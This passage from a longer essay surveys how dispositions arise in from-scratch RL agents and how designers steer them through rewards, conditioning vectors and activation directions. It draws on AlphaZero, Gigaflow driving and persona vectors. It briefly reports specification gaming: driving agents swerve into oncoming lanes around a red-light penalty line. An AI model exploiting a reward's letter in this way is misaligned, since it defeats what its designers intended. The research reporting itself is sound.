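Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, came closer to the biologists' method. For each combination of three standard algorithms and five Atari video games, they trained ten agents from different seeds, then recorded 100 games from every finished agent. The repeated games make it possible to compare variation within an agent with variation between agents. In one set of ten, every agent had much the same spread of scores, so nearly all the variation was within agents. In a set trained on Space Invaders, the pooled scores fell into two clusters that reflected differences between agents. In a set trained on Q\*bert, each agent's own scores fell into two clusters, and agents seldom got the average score.

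However, scores are a poor measure of how an agent behaves. Two agents can get the same score by playing very differently, and an agent with a consistent style can score differently from game to game because of luck.

### What AlphaZero's training runs have in common

The best evidence on conduct comes from chess. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues trained AlphaZero several times from different random seeds and saved the network at intervals (*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2021). The team included former world champion Vladimir Kramnik.

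"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" used linear probes to find which human chess concepts could be read from the network's activations, when in training each one appeared, and in which layer. The concepts tested ranged from simple facts, such as whether a side has both its bishops, to the chess program Stockfish's overall score for a position. Many became readable, and the concepts developed in much the same way in a second training run.

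McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the network's estimate of who was winning from a few human concepts. Early in training the best predictor was material, meaning how many pieces of each kind the two sides have. King safety and piece mobility became important later. The network's implicit values for pawns, knights and the other pieces settled close to the ones beginners learn from books.

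The runs also developed similar habits in the opening. Each began by giving all 20 legal first moves about the same probability. After a million training steps, the choice of first move was about as uncertain as a choice among seven or eight equally likely moves. Standard openings became prominent quickly, between roughly 25,000 and 60,000 steps. DeepMind's original report on AlphaZero, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), had already shown that the program discovered common human openings independently and played them often in training.

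A measure of repeatability would not detect these shared habits, but they are still dispositions. They must come from chess itself, the reward and the design of the program, which all the runs share. They also weaken the idea that an agent trained without human data must be alien, since much of what AlphaZero learned to prioritize was already in chess textbooks.

### Where the runs differ

The Ruy Lopez is one of the oldest openings in chess. White's third move brings out a bishop to put pressure on a black knight. Black can respond by developing the other knight, which players call the Berlin defence, or by pushing a pawn to challenge the bishop. McGrath and colleagues report the probabilities that four trained networks gave to Black's replies, before any search:

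| Black's third move | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 (Berlin defence) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| Bishop to c5 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Two networks strongly prefer the Berlin defence and the other two strongly prefer the pawn move. If each reply counts as 1 when it is the Berlin defence and 0 otherwise, the variance between the four runs is about 0.18 and the average variance within a run is about 0.07. Repeatability, $R$, is therefore roughly 0.71, nearly twice the average for animals. For the bishop move $R$ is below 0.001, although every run avoids that move about 99 times in 100.

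The 0.71 is weak evidence, since there were only four runs and McGrath and colleagues picked this opening because it was interesting. AlphaZero also searches before making a real move, which could change the probabilities. Most importantly, a preference in one position falls well short of consistency across situations.

McGrath and colleagues were not surprised by the split, because there is no major difference between the two replies in chess theory. Individual dispositions ought to appear in exactly such cases, since equally good moves earn the same expected reward.

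### Descriptions of AlphaZero's style

Strong players readily describe chess programs in terms of temperament. Before seeing the team's measurements, Kramnik studied random samples of 100 games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training and easily found recurring themes. The version saved at 32,000 training steps underestimated the attacks of the 64,000-step version, which would sacrifice pieces for a long-term advantage. The 128,000-step version sometimes accepted those sacrifices, defended well and won with the extra material.

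The 64,000-step network had the same weights in both matches, but an observer might call it a bold attacker after seeing only the match against the weaker version, or reckless after seeing only the match against the stronger one. A good part of its apparent temperament therefore came from the opponent.

A described style is also weak evidence of an inner trait because a sacrifice may just be the best move, and any player strong enough to see that will make it, regardless of character. Evidence of a preference for sacrifices would have to come from positions where quiet moves are equally good and the program still tends to sacrifice.

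Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero acquired tactical skill (short forcing sequences) before positional skill (slow manoeuvring). To test this, he chose ten tactical openings and ten positional ones, and the team played 1,000 games from each set for each pair of versions. From 32,000 to 64,000 training steps, AlphaZero's strength rose by an estimated 365 rating points in the tactical openings and 343 in the positional ones. From 64,000 to 128,000 steps, the gains were 152 and 123. McGrath and colleagues call the difference between the two sets marginal.

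One description of AlphaZero's style has some support from inside its network. Sadler and Regan, who wrote a 2019 book about AlphaZero's games, suggested that it evaluates material imbalances differently from Stockfish. McGrath and colleagues found that Stockfish's version of this concept became harder to read from the later layers of the trained network, as one would expect if AlphaZero used a different version. But this difference from Stockfish is little evidence of whether one run of AlphaZero differs from another.

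### Predicting an agent from its past

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind tested prediction much more directly in *Machine Theory of Mind*. They built a neural network, the observer, solely to predict what other agents would do from observations of them. "Theory of mind" is psychologists' term for the human ability to work out what other people want and believe.

The agents were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, without examples of human play. They moved through mazes of 11 by 11 squares with randomly placed walls and four coloured objects. At each step an agent could move in one of four directions or stay put. It earned a reward of 1 for visiting a particular square, the subgoal, and another 1 for then reaching its preferred object. Reaching any of the other three objects ended the episode without further reward.

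The agents came in three designs. Blind agents could not see the maze but remembered their previous actions and rewards. A second group could see the 5 by 5 area around them but had no memory, and a third had both sight and memory.

The observer had three parts. A character network read a record of the agent's behaviour in each of several past mazes and turned every record into a short list of numbers. Adding these lists gave the agent's character embedding:

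$$e_{\text{char}}=\sum_j f(\tau_j)$$

Here $\tau_j$ is the record of every state and action in past episode $j$, and $f$ is the character network. A mental-state network similarly embedded the current episode so far as $e_{\text{mental}}$. A prediction network then used both embeddings and the current state of a new maze to predict the agent's next action, which objects the agent would reach, and which squares it would visit.

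Rabinowitz and colleagues trained all three parts of the observer together to predict the behaviour of 120 agents. The observer received only the agents' behaviour, with no information about their designs or preferred objects. They then tested it on 120 new agents, after showing it four past episodes from each.

The loss for predictions of the next action is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the observer gave to the action the agent took. A lower loss is better. The right-hand column converts each loss into a typical probability.

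| What the observer used | Loss on new agents | Typical probability of the actual move |
|---|---|---|
| Current state of the maze only | 1.12 | 33% |
| Current state and this episode so far | 0.98 | 38% |
| Current state and character embedding | 0.86 | 42% |
| All of these | 0.73 | 48% |
| All of these, but with another agent's character embedding | 1.69 | 18% |

Knowing how an agent had behaved in other mazes helped the observer more than knowing what it had done so far in the current one. In the last row, an observer given the wrong agent's character embedding did slightly worse than guessing evenly among the five actions, which would give each a probability of 20%. The embedding must therefore have contained information about the particular agent.

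Character mattered even more for predicting which objects an agent would reach. The loss fell from 0.36 with the current state alone to 0.16 with the character embedding. Adding the current episode reduced it only to 0.14.

The observer could see the whole maze, so the improvement from the embedding came from something about the agent that the situation did not explain. The past episodes took place in different mazes, so the observer could not succeed by memorising what the agent did on a particular square.

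### How much of this character the designers put there

These figures make the experiment look like stronger evidence of spontaneous character than it is, because Rabinowitz and colleagues chose the main differences between the agents. They decided which agents could see and remember, and the reward determined which object an agent preferred. In a version that restricted how much information the observer's embedding could hold, two of its dimensions came to represent the agent's design and two more its preferred object, which were the experimenters' own categories.

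The test agents were also less varied than their number suggests. The team made four agents from each of 30 trained networks by swapping the objects in the network's input, so that a network that sought the blue object would seek the pink one instead. They had also kept only the best 20 of every 33 training runs, which removed some of the more unusual networks.

The restricted embedding separated the agents that had sight but no memory into two groups that the team had not known about. When the team compared the predictions for the two groups, they found that one group explored a maze by keeping a wall on the left and the other by keeping a wall on the right. Either rule lets an agent without memory explore systematically. The agents had the same design and the same kind of reward, so the choice of side presumably came from the random seed.

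The wall-following habit is a small example, but it has several properties of character. It persists from one maze to another, differs between individual agents, and helps an observer predict behaviour in new mazes. People also recognised the habit as soon as they saw it laid out, because wall-following rules already had names.

The blind agents, by contrast, did not develop dispositions to match their rewards. Each agent's reward favored one object, but without sight the agent could not act on that preference, and the observer could not discover which object it was. Knowing an agent's reward is therefore not enough to know how it will behave.

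### The sources of a disposition

An agent trained from scratch has no people to imitate, so its dispositions must come from how its training works, most obviously from its reward. In another experiment with the same kind of maze, Rabinowitz and colleagues used agents that calculated their best route instead of learning it. Most lost 0.01 in reward for each move and would cross the maze for their favourite object. Another group lost 0.5 for each move. Every object was worth less than 1, so these agents rarely gained by going far even for a favourite, and they generally took the nearest object. An onlooker might call them lazy or greedy. The observer learned to recognise such an agent from a single episode, and then no longer predicted that it would consistently seek out a particular object.

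Many tasks involve several goals, such as speed and accuracy. Govoni and colleagues note that such tasks usually have a range of best solutions, each of which can improve on one goal only by giving up some of another. The weights that designers give to the goals determine whether the agent is hasty or careful.

An agent's patience depends on its discount factor, $\gamma$, which is between 0 and 1. In most reinforcement learning, a reward $r_t$ that arrives after $t$ steps is worth only $\gamma^t r_t$ now. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 at once or a reward of 3 after ten steps. With $\gamma=0.95$, the later reward is worth $3\times0.95^{10}\approx1.8$, so the agent waits. With $\gamma=0.85$, it is worth about 0.6, so the agent takes the 1. Its choice switches at about $\gamma=0.9$. AlphaZero's training has no discount factor, so a win after 100 moves counts as much as a win after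 20.

An agent's attitude to risk can come from how it summarises uncertain outcomes. An ordinary agent compares averages, so it prefers an even chance of 0 or 2.4 to a certain 1. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole range of possible returns and how likely each is, so designers can make the agent give more weight to the good outcomes or the bad ones. An agent that considers only the average of the worst half of outcomes would value the gamble at 0 and take the certain 1.

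The scale of the reward can have a similar effect without any special method. Under AlphaZero's scoring, a certain draw is worth exactly as much as an even chance of winning or losing. If designers used the points system of football, with 3 for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss, the agent would give up a certain draw for any chance of winning above one third. Commentators would probably say that it had become more adventurous. (Patience and risk are the least tested of these sources. That they change an agent's choices follows from the definitions, but Govoni and colleagues describe possible mechanisms and do not report an experiment that measures the results as individual traits.)

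Search also shapes the network's dispositions. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where their probe for Stockfish's score was most wrong. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. They attribute this to a difference in how the two programs search. Stockfish searches further when pieces are being exchanged, so its scoring formula can leave out captures that are about to happen. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for them. The network's sensitivity to these captures, which a person might call alertness to danger, results from where the search stops.

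Opponents and partners also shape an agent. Reward discourages lasting habits in games like rock-paper-scissors, but Govoni and colleagues cite the opposite case from evolutionary game theory, where consistent behavior can benefit an agent because others know what to expect. They add that developers often train groups of agents with shared weights, which limits how much individuals can differ. Groups trained in separate runs can settle on incompatible conventions.

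The random seed determines much of what the other sources leave open. It affects the initial weights and, through the agent's early actions, the experiences it learns from. Govoni and colleagues describe how the "hot stove effect" can make the influence of an early accident permanent. An agent that gets a bad result the first time it tries an option avoids that option afterwards, and so never finds out that it is usually good.

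Something similar could explain why different training runs of AlphaZero favored different replies to the Ruy Lopez. Its search and its network reinforce each other's move choices, so if two replies are equally good, a slight early lead for one could grow until the network almost always chooses it. McGrath and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits both the strength of each run's preference and the differences between runs.

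It is less clear how much agents' characters can differ by chance. Govoni and colleagues doubt that randomness alone would reliably produce individual differences as wide as those in animals. Their simulations of animal behaviour produced a range of equally successful strategies, but the simulations used evolutionary algorithms, which breed a population of agents. Nobody has yet tested whether this variety would still appear if each agent learned by itself.

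### How these dispositions differ from a persona

From-scratch agents can pass the test of prediction, at least in small mazes and with differences that were mostly built in. They have passed the test of consistency in a narrower sense. Handedness persists from maze to maze, while the opening preferences of AlphaZero's runs are strong but concern a single position. A proper measurement would require perhaps 20 runs and a large set of positions with several equally good moves, to test whether some runs favour sharp moves throughout and others quiet ones.

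Even a good result there would leave a large gap between such an agent and a persona, because a persona's traits are correlated. A person who learns that a character cheats can guess much else about him, because the traits already occurred together in people and in stories. There is no comparable reason to expect an agent that keeps the wall on its left to be cautious, or a network that often plays the Berlin defence to trade queens early. If such an agent's habits do form clusters, the clusters will follow the structure of the task, and people will have to discover them by experiment.

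The character embedding is a compact description that predicts an agent's behaviour, but it belongs to the observer, so it is no substitute for a persona either. The agents in the mazes cannot take it as input, so changing it would change the observer's forecast but not the agent.

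## Handles that designers can build

Developers steer a language model mainly with words. The quickest way is to write a system prompt, a block of text at the start of a conversation. For example, a developer might use one to tell the model to be a patient maths tutor who never gives the answer away. The model learned in pretraining what patience means and what a patient tutor does after a pupil's third wrong answer, so the developer does not have to spell this out.

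Developers also use words during training. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues gave a model a list of written principles and had it criticise and rewrite its own answers to follow them. The model then judged which of two answers better fitted a principle, and those judgements supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) describes a version of this method for personality. The model writes messages relevant to a trait such as curiosity, writes several replies that express the trait, and ranks them by how well they fit it. Training then makes replies like the highest-ranked ones more likely.

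In the formula for prediction, a system prompt is simply part of the history $h$. It gives more weight to characters whom people would call patient, and those characters bring habits that the prompt never mentioned. Constitutions and character training have a similar effect that lasts. A few words can therefore govern a great deal of behaviour, although they can also bring in unwanted habits along with the wanted ones. (Researchers can adjust some traits inside the network too, with what they call persona vectors.)

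A designer cannot make AlphaZero cautious by telling it to be. The designer could connect a text input to its network, but the word "cautious" would be an arbitrary string of symbols until training tied it to the network's behavior. The designer can still change the reward, change the network's other inputs, or choose among several trained policies.

### Manners as penalties

Sony AI had to teach racing etiquette without words when it built Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent for the PlayStation racing game Gran Turismo. Sophy, described in *Outracing Champion Gran Turismo Drivers with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wurman, Barrett et al., 2022), learned from reward, without human demonstrations. Racing drivers are supposed to leave each other room and avoid causing crashes, but nobody has written these rules precisely enough for a program to apply, and stewards decide blame case by case.

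The team rewarded progress along the track and overtaking, and penalised leaving the course or hitting a wall. For etiquette, they added penalties for contact with another car, with extra ones for rear-ending it and for collisions that looked like the agent's fault. These terms were hard to balance. Some versions were too timid and gave way where a human racer would have held their line, while others were so aggressive that they forced opponents off the road.

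In July 2021 a team of leading human drivers beat Sophy's team by 86 points to 70. Sophy's team won the rematch that October by 104 to 52. Between the two events, the developers enlarged the network, adjusted some inputs and rewards, and changed the mix of opponents in training, so the reward alone does not explain how the final version drove.

Designers can make an agent keep its distance by raising its collision penalty, but this takes much more work than writing a prompt. The developers had to guess which measurable events courteous driving avoids, set a penalty for each, train an agent, watch it race and then revise the penalties.

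OpenAI used a reward setting with a more human name. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in 2019, controlled five heroes at once. Each hero earned its own rewards for things like killing enemies and collecting gold. As Berner, Brockman and colleagues explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a parameter called team spirit determined how much of this the heroes shared. With $\rho_i$ for hero $i$'s own reward, $\bar\rho$ for the team's average and $\alpha$ for team spirit, the hero's reward in training was

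$$r_i=(1-\alpha)\,\rho_i+\alpha\,\bar\rho$$

Suppose a hero can give up 1 point so that each of its four teammates gains 0.5. The team gains 1 point in total, or 0.2 per hero. The sacrifice changes the hero's reward by $-(1-\alpha)+0.2\alpha$, which is positive only if $\alpha$ is above about 0.83. Raising $\alpha$ past that value switches training from discouraging the sacrifice to encouraging it.

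OpenAI started training with a low value and raised it toward 1. When heroes share all their rewards from the beginning, each one's reward depends heavily on what the other four do, so it is hard to learn which of its own actions helped.

"Team spirit" is a fair name for the parameter, but it suggests more than the formula contains. A person with team spirit might refuse to abandon a teammate, whereas a hero at $\alpha=1$ will sacrifice a teammate as readily as itself if that raises the team's total.

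Both handles act on the agent only through training, so changing a penalty afterwards does not affect a finished network. To make an agent that people can adjust later, designers have to train a range of behaviours and keep a way to choose among them.

### Successor features

One way to choose among policies is to record what each of them does separately from how much anyone values it. Designers pick some features of behaviour, $\phi$, such as metres of progress and number of collisions. The successor features of a policy $\pi$ are the totals it can expect for each one, starting with action $a$ in state $s$:

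$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{i}\phi_{t+i}\;\middle|\;s_t=s,\,a_t=a\right]$$

*Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) credits the idea to Barreto and colleagues (2017). If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights $w$, then the policy's value is $\psi^{\pi}\cdot w$, the sum of each feature's expected total times its weight. As *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025) notes, $\psi$ has the same form as an ordinary estimate of future reward, with features in place of rewards, so the usual learning methods can estimate it. The policy's value under new weights can then be calculated by multiplication and addition, without further training. *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) describes each weight as a "preference"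 for its feature, so $w$ is about as close as an agent of this kind can come to having a written temperament.

Suppose a designer has trained two drivers. On a typical trip the cautious one makes 8 units of progress with 0.1 collisions, so its $\psi$ is (8, 0.1). The aggressive one makes 10 units with 1.0 collisions, so its $\psi$ is (10, 1.0).

| Weights for progress and collisions | Value of cautious driver | Value of aggressive driver | Choice |
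|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −5) | 7.5 | 5.0 | Cautious |
| (1, −1) | 7.9 | 9.0 | Aggressive |
| (1, +5) | 8.5 | 15.0 | Aggressive |

The choice switches when the weight on collisions is about −2.2. In the second row, the aggressive driver wins despite its collisions because it gets further. In the third row, collisions account for 4.5 points of its 6.5-point lead.

A feature that lets people tell an agent to avoid collisions also lets them tell it to seek collisions, as in the last row, and nothing in the arithmetic shows that this is a mistake. A designer who wants collisions to matter more could produce that row with one wrong sign by forgetting that the program already stores penalties as negative numbers.

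People can also ask a language model for a reckless driver. But a developer who misspells "careful" in a prompt will usually still get a careful assistant, because the rest of the text makes the meaning clear. A numerical weight has no surrounding text to correct a sign error, so if a designer enters +5 instead of −5, the agent will act on +5.

Choosing between two existing drivers at least limits the damage, since neither of them learned to hunt for collisions. The usual method goes further and mixes policies step by step. In each state the agent takes

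$$a=\arg\max_{a'}\;\max_i\;\psi^{\pi_i}(s,a')\cdot w$$

so it can drive like the aggressive policy on an empty road and like the cautious one at a junction. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) gives the guarantee that makes this attractive: with accurate estimates, the combined policy does at least as well as any policy in the set. "Well" here means as measured by $w$. With the sign reversed, the guarantee still holds, and the mixed policy may manage more collisions than the aggressive driver did.

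Successor features also miss whatever the designers left out of $\phi$. If $\phi$ covers only progress and collisions, two drivers that match on both have the same successor features, even if one brakes so hard that its passengers feel sick. An agent can learn its own features, but then people have to find out what each one measures before they can weight it sensibly.

### One driving policy with many styles

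Designers can train a single network that takes the weights $w$ as an extra input, called a conditioning vector, instead of storing several policies. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple did this for driving in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). They trained one network of about six million parameters in a simulator called Gigaflow, where it controlled up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians on the same streets. The network drove 1.6 billion simulated kilometres and never trained on recorded human driving.

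The reward mixed several things: reaching the destination, avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane, obeying red lights and stop signs, and not accelerating too harshly. Each agent drew its own random weights for these, and the network received the weights of whichever agent it was controlling. In simplified form the objective was

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{w}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi(\cdot\mid s,w)}\!\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\phi_t\cdot w\right]$$

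The weights are both an input to the policy and part of the reward. A network that ignored them would drive the same way whether the penalty for a collision was large or almost zero, and would earn less reward as a result. Training therefore favors networks that use the weights. The designers deliberately included them as a character variable, which AlphaZero's objective lacks.

The agents' driving styles varied continuously. Some drove cautiously, others were likely to run red lights, and a few would drive against traffic. After training, an engineer can set the numbers by hand. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that reducing the red-light weight made the policy more likely to run a light when doing so served its other goals. In a long test where every agent had safety-first settings, the agents averaged over 3 million kilometres between incidents. That is far better than the human record,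 but the comparison favours the agents, because human drivers share the road with people who drive differently from them.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, checked more closely how well such handles work. They followed the Gigaflow recipe on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and counted events near the end of training. Vehicles with a collision weight below 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, crashed much more often. Pairs in which both vehicles had a weight that low made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. At least one vehicle had a weight below 0.1 in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of pairs would include such a vehicle by chance. When one vehicle had a low weight, the other vehicle's weight made little difference.

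The handles differed in how finely they controlled behaviour. One number set how far from the centre of its lane each vehicle should drive, and the vehicles followed it closely over nearly the whole range. Vehicles with a very low weight on the penalty for leaving the road left it more often, but raising the weight above 0.25 changed nothing, presumably because the penalty already gave them enough incentive to stay on the road.

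*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), which trains a camera-based driver from a Gigaflow-style teacher, calls these styles "driving personas". Sisask and colleagues drew most of the weights independently, so the traits are not correlated as they are in a language model's persona. A vehicle with a low weight on red lights is no more likely than any other to have a low weight on collisions. Independent weights give designers cleaner control, but they must set each one.

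Sisask and colleagues introduced the random weights mainly to make the policy robust, rather than steerable, by filling the streets with different kinds of driver. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) illustrates why that variety helps. Its self-play drivers, trained on a simple fixed reward, hardly ever caused a collision among copies of themselves, but they did not match that record in traffic controlled by a standard rule-based driver model, even after 100 billion training steps. The paper describes reward conditioning as a very effective remedy that requires lengthy training, since Gigaflow's ran for ten days.

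Designers can also adjust the handle automatically. When a finished self-play policy fails, *CounterPlay* (2026) returns it to a moment before the failure and tries again with different reward weights. A different style may succeed where the original failed, and the successful attempt can then be used to repair the policy.

### Families whose members have no names

Agent57, which DeepMind presented in 2020, likewise leaves the choice of style to an algorithm. It was the first agent to score above a standard human baseline on all 57 games in a common Atari test set. According to *Agent57* (2020) by Badia, Piot and colleagues, its network represents 32 policies that differ in two numbers. One is $\beta$, the weight of a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, which the agent receives on top of the game's score:

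$$r = r_{\text{game}}+\beta\,r_{\text{novelty}}$$

The other is the discount factor $\gamma$, which sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. The exploratory policies have a high $\beta$ and a lower $\gamma$, while the most exploitative one has a higher $\gamma$ and gets no reward for novelty ($\beta=0$). Before each game, a simple rule selects one of the 32 policies, usually the one with the best recent scores but occasionally another.

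These settings roughly correspond to curiosity and patience. The selection rule uses whatever mixture earns points at that stage of training in that game, and nobody sets them to suit a person.

In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) trained a team of AlphaZero players inside one network. The network's setting is an input that identifies the player and has no other preassigned meaning. The players earned rewards for winning and for behaving differently from one another. Chess allows such differences wherever several moves are about equally good.

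The team of AlphaZero players solved twice as many of the study's hard chess puzzles as a single AlphaZero. The players came to specialise in different openings, and picking the most suitable player for each opening added about 50 rating points. So training on reward alone, without human games, can produce useful variety.

The player number gives designers incomplete control. Switching from player 3 to player 7 will change how the program plays, but nobody can tell how from the numbers alone. The input becomes a handle only after someone studies the games, finds out that one player is good in a certain opening, and writes this down. In Gigaflow, the designers could name the handles from the start because they had chosen the reward terms. With numbered players, people have to observe the behaviour before they can name it, if they can find any names that fit.

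### Borrowed words

Some researchers have tried to get names in advance from a language model. In *Persona Dynamics*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025) built agents called PANDA for text adventure games, in which the player types commands such as "open window". The agents learn from reward which commands are worth most. They are not from-scratch agents, because a language model suggests the commands they choose from.

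A second language model works as a personality classifier. It rates each command as high, neutral or low on a trait, $C=1$, 0 or −1, and the agent adds the rating to its own estimate of the command's value:

$$Q'(s,a)=Q(s,a)+\lambda\,C(s,a)$$

A positive $\lambda$ pushes the agent toward the trait and a negative one pushes it away. Lim and colleagues used eight traits from human psychology, including openness, agreeableness and psychopathy, which gave 16 kinds of agent, one high and one low in each trait.

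They then compared how often each agent chose high-trait rather than low-trait commands, relative to an agent without guidance. In the first 50 games, 15 of the 16 agents shifted in the intended direction. By the last 50 games, the shift had weakened in 11 of those 15. The shift toward low openness shrank from −1.00 to −0.17, and the shift toward high Machiavellianism (a taste for manipulation) shrank from 0.44 to 0.02. The remaining agent was meant to be high in psychopathy but shifted the wrong way in the first 50 games, and further in the last 50.

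Lim and colleagues attribute the fading to the policy's improvement during training. Under the formula, this could happen because $C$ never exceeds 1, while the differences between $Q$ values can grow as the agent learns which commands earn points. Suppose that $\lambda=1$, that the agent chooses between two commands with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q'}$, and that the classifier gives one command $C=1$ and the other $C=0$. If their $Q$ values are equal, the agent picks the first command 73% of the time. If it later learns that the second is worth 3 points more, the figure falls to 12%, even though the classifier's scores have not changed.

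High openness was one of the exceptions, rising from 0.45 to 0.58. Agents guided toward high openness also scored best, averaging 6.5 points, compared with 5.6 for unguided agents and 4.4 for those guided toward low openness. Adventure games reward exploration, so the guidance and the reward favored the same behavior. This cannot fully explain the exceptions, because the push toward low narcissism also held steady, even though agents with low narcissism scored slightly worse than unguided ones.

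The borrowed personality terms also changed meaning when applied to game commands. The classifier was nearly perfect on items from the questionnaires that its training data came from, but it was right only 51% of the time on essays by real people, where guessing would get 33%. Game commands are even less like the questionnaire items. When Lim and colleagues compared the agents' choices with those of human players, the players agreed most often with the high-psychopathy agent. This doesn't necessarily mean the players were psychopaths, because a game can require violence. In *Zork*, for example, the player has to kill a troll with a sword to get past it.

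*One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) uses whole character descriptions to condition a single policy that controls NPCs (non-player characters, the background figures in a video game). Each description combines an occupation with a personality profile. A language model turns the description into a list of numbers, which the policy receives as its conditioning vector, and the policy learns from reward what to do. In the main experiment, four NPCs live on a small grid and choose among 20 actions, such as focused work or resting alone.

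To check whether the descriptions had any effect, the study tested whether a program could identify, from a character's behaviour, which of 60 descriptions had produced it. All 60 had occupations that were absent from the policy's training. The program was right 17.0% of the time, compared with 1.7% expected by chance.

This success depended on an extra term in training, a consistency loss that makes behaviour traceable to its description. In its standard form, with $z$ for a numerical summary of the behaviour, $p$ for the description behind it, and $T$ for a constant, the loss is

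$$-\log\frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(z,p)/T}}{\sum_{p'}e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(z,p')/T}}$$

The term is small when the behaviour resembles its own description more than it resembles the others. Without this term, identification fell to 1.7%, exactly chance, while the average reward rose from 104.1 to 118.4 because the characters earned more by ignoring their descriptions. A small part of the reward already favoured actions that suited the character, but it was too weak to matter.

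The study repeated the comparison in three games from Melting Pot, a collection of social dilemmas for artificial agents. Without the consistency loss, behaviour still varied with the description at least as much as before, but the descriptions could no longer be recovered from the behaviour. The recovery test uses an encoder that the consistency loss seems to train, so removing the loss may have damaged the test as well as the link between description and behaviour. If the result holds, an input can change an agent's behaviour considerably without being a handle, because nobody can predict the change from the description.

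People could only partly recognise the characters from their actions. Thirty people read lists of actions and chose which of two descriptions had produced each list. They were right in 68% of 900 judgements, where guessing would give 50%. For half of the 30 lists, at least 80% of answers were correct, but for five lists fewer than 40% were, meaning that readers usually chose the wrong description.

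Comparing these two projects with Gigaflow suggests that a conditioning input keeps its effect when it changes the agent's reward enough to make a change in behavior worthwhile, as it does in Gigaflow. In the other two projects, the agents' reward depends weakly or not at all on PANDA's classifier or the NPC descriptions, and these tend to lose their effect as the agents get better at earning reward, unless a separate training term prevents it.

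### Conduct that no handle covers

Designers can make an agent more careful, more patient or more generous to its teammates, and can choose by how much. A conditioning vector lets them do this even after training. For a known task where only a few things matter, this may give better control than a prompt, because designers can measure the effect of each number they set. However, they cannot adjust conduct that they did not think to measure.

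Sisask and colleagues gave their cars no reward or penalty at stop lines, because their map did not distinguish stop signs from signs to give way and they did not want cars to stop unnecessarily. They then set up 63 scenes in which a car from a side road and a car on the main road would collide if both kept going. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes. When the team hid the stop lines from the network, only one scene came out differently. The cars had learned to avoid each other but not who is supposed to go first. A higher collision weight would not teach them this, since they were not colliding.

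Red lights did have a weight, which the team set to its maximum for their tests. Although people called it a red-light penalty, it penalized vehicles for crossing a red line drawn across the lane leading into the junction. In roughly 16% of the 110 red-light violations the team inspected, the car had swerved into the oncoming lane and driven around the end of the line.

No reward term concerned giving way to pedestrians, yet the policy stopped for 39% of those waiting at a crossing and gave way to 85% of those already walking, usually by passing behind them. If the people of Tartu wanted more courtesy, the developers would have to add a new reward term and train again, because no existing setting controls this behavior.

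The borrowed descriptions in *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* have a similar limit. The paper tested 50 new characters, many based on figures from popular video games, without retraining the policy. For 43 of them, at least one of the character's three most common actions matched its author's intention. Several of the seven failures had causes other than the descriptions. For example, a caretaker who protects his family could not act the part because the 20 available actions did not include protecting anyone.

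A language model prompted to "drive courteously" can draw on what people have written about courtesy at stop lines, around pedestrians and in many other situations the prompt doesn't mention. An agent trained from scratch has no such background, so designers must define what counts as the behaviour each handle controls. This can be hard even for a familiar rule. Sisask and colleagues have not yet found a general way for a program to decide whether a car gave way at a stop line, and they suggest learning such behaviour from human drivers instead.

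## Looking for traits inside the network

Designers have to build a reward term or a conditioning vector into an agent before they train it. A trained network might also contain features that nobody planned but that could be used to adjust the agent's behavior. Researchers look for these features in the network's activations, using much the same method for agents trained from scratch as for language models.

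At a given layer, or stage of the computation, the activations form a long list of numbers $h$. Researchers gather examples that have some property and examples that lack it, average the activations over each group, and subtract one average from the other:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{with}}-\bar h_{\text{without}}$$

They call $v$ a direction because it points from one group's typical activations to the other's. They can estimate the property in a new case by measuring how far its activations lie along $v$. They can also try to change the property by steering, which means replacing $h$ with $h+\alpha v$ while the network runs. If steering works, a positive $\alpha$ strengthens the property and a negative $\alpha$ weakens it. Karvonen made his skill vector for a chess-playing language model this way.

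Steering therefore lets researchers test whether a disposition has an internal cause.

### Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues applied the method to personality traits in language models and called the results persona vectors. Lambert's textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes the steps. Researchers name a trait and briefly describe it, for example defining sycophancy as excessive agreeableness and flattery. A second language model turns the description into pairs of system prompts, one encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it. The model under study writes answers under both kinds of prompt, and the persona vector is the difference between its average activations in the two cases.

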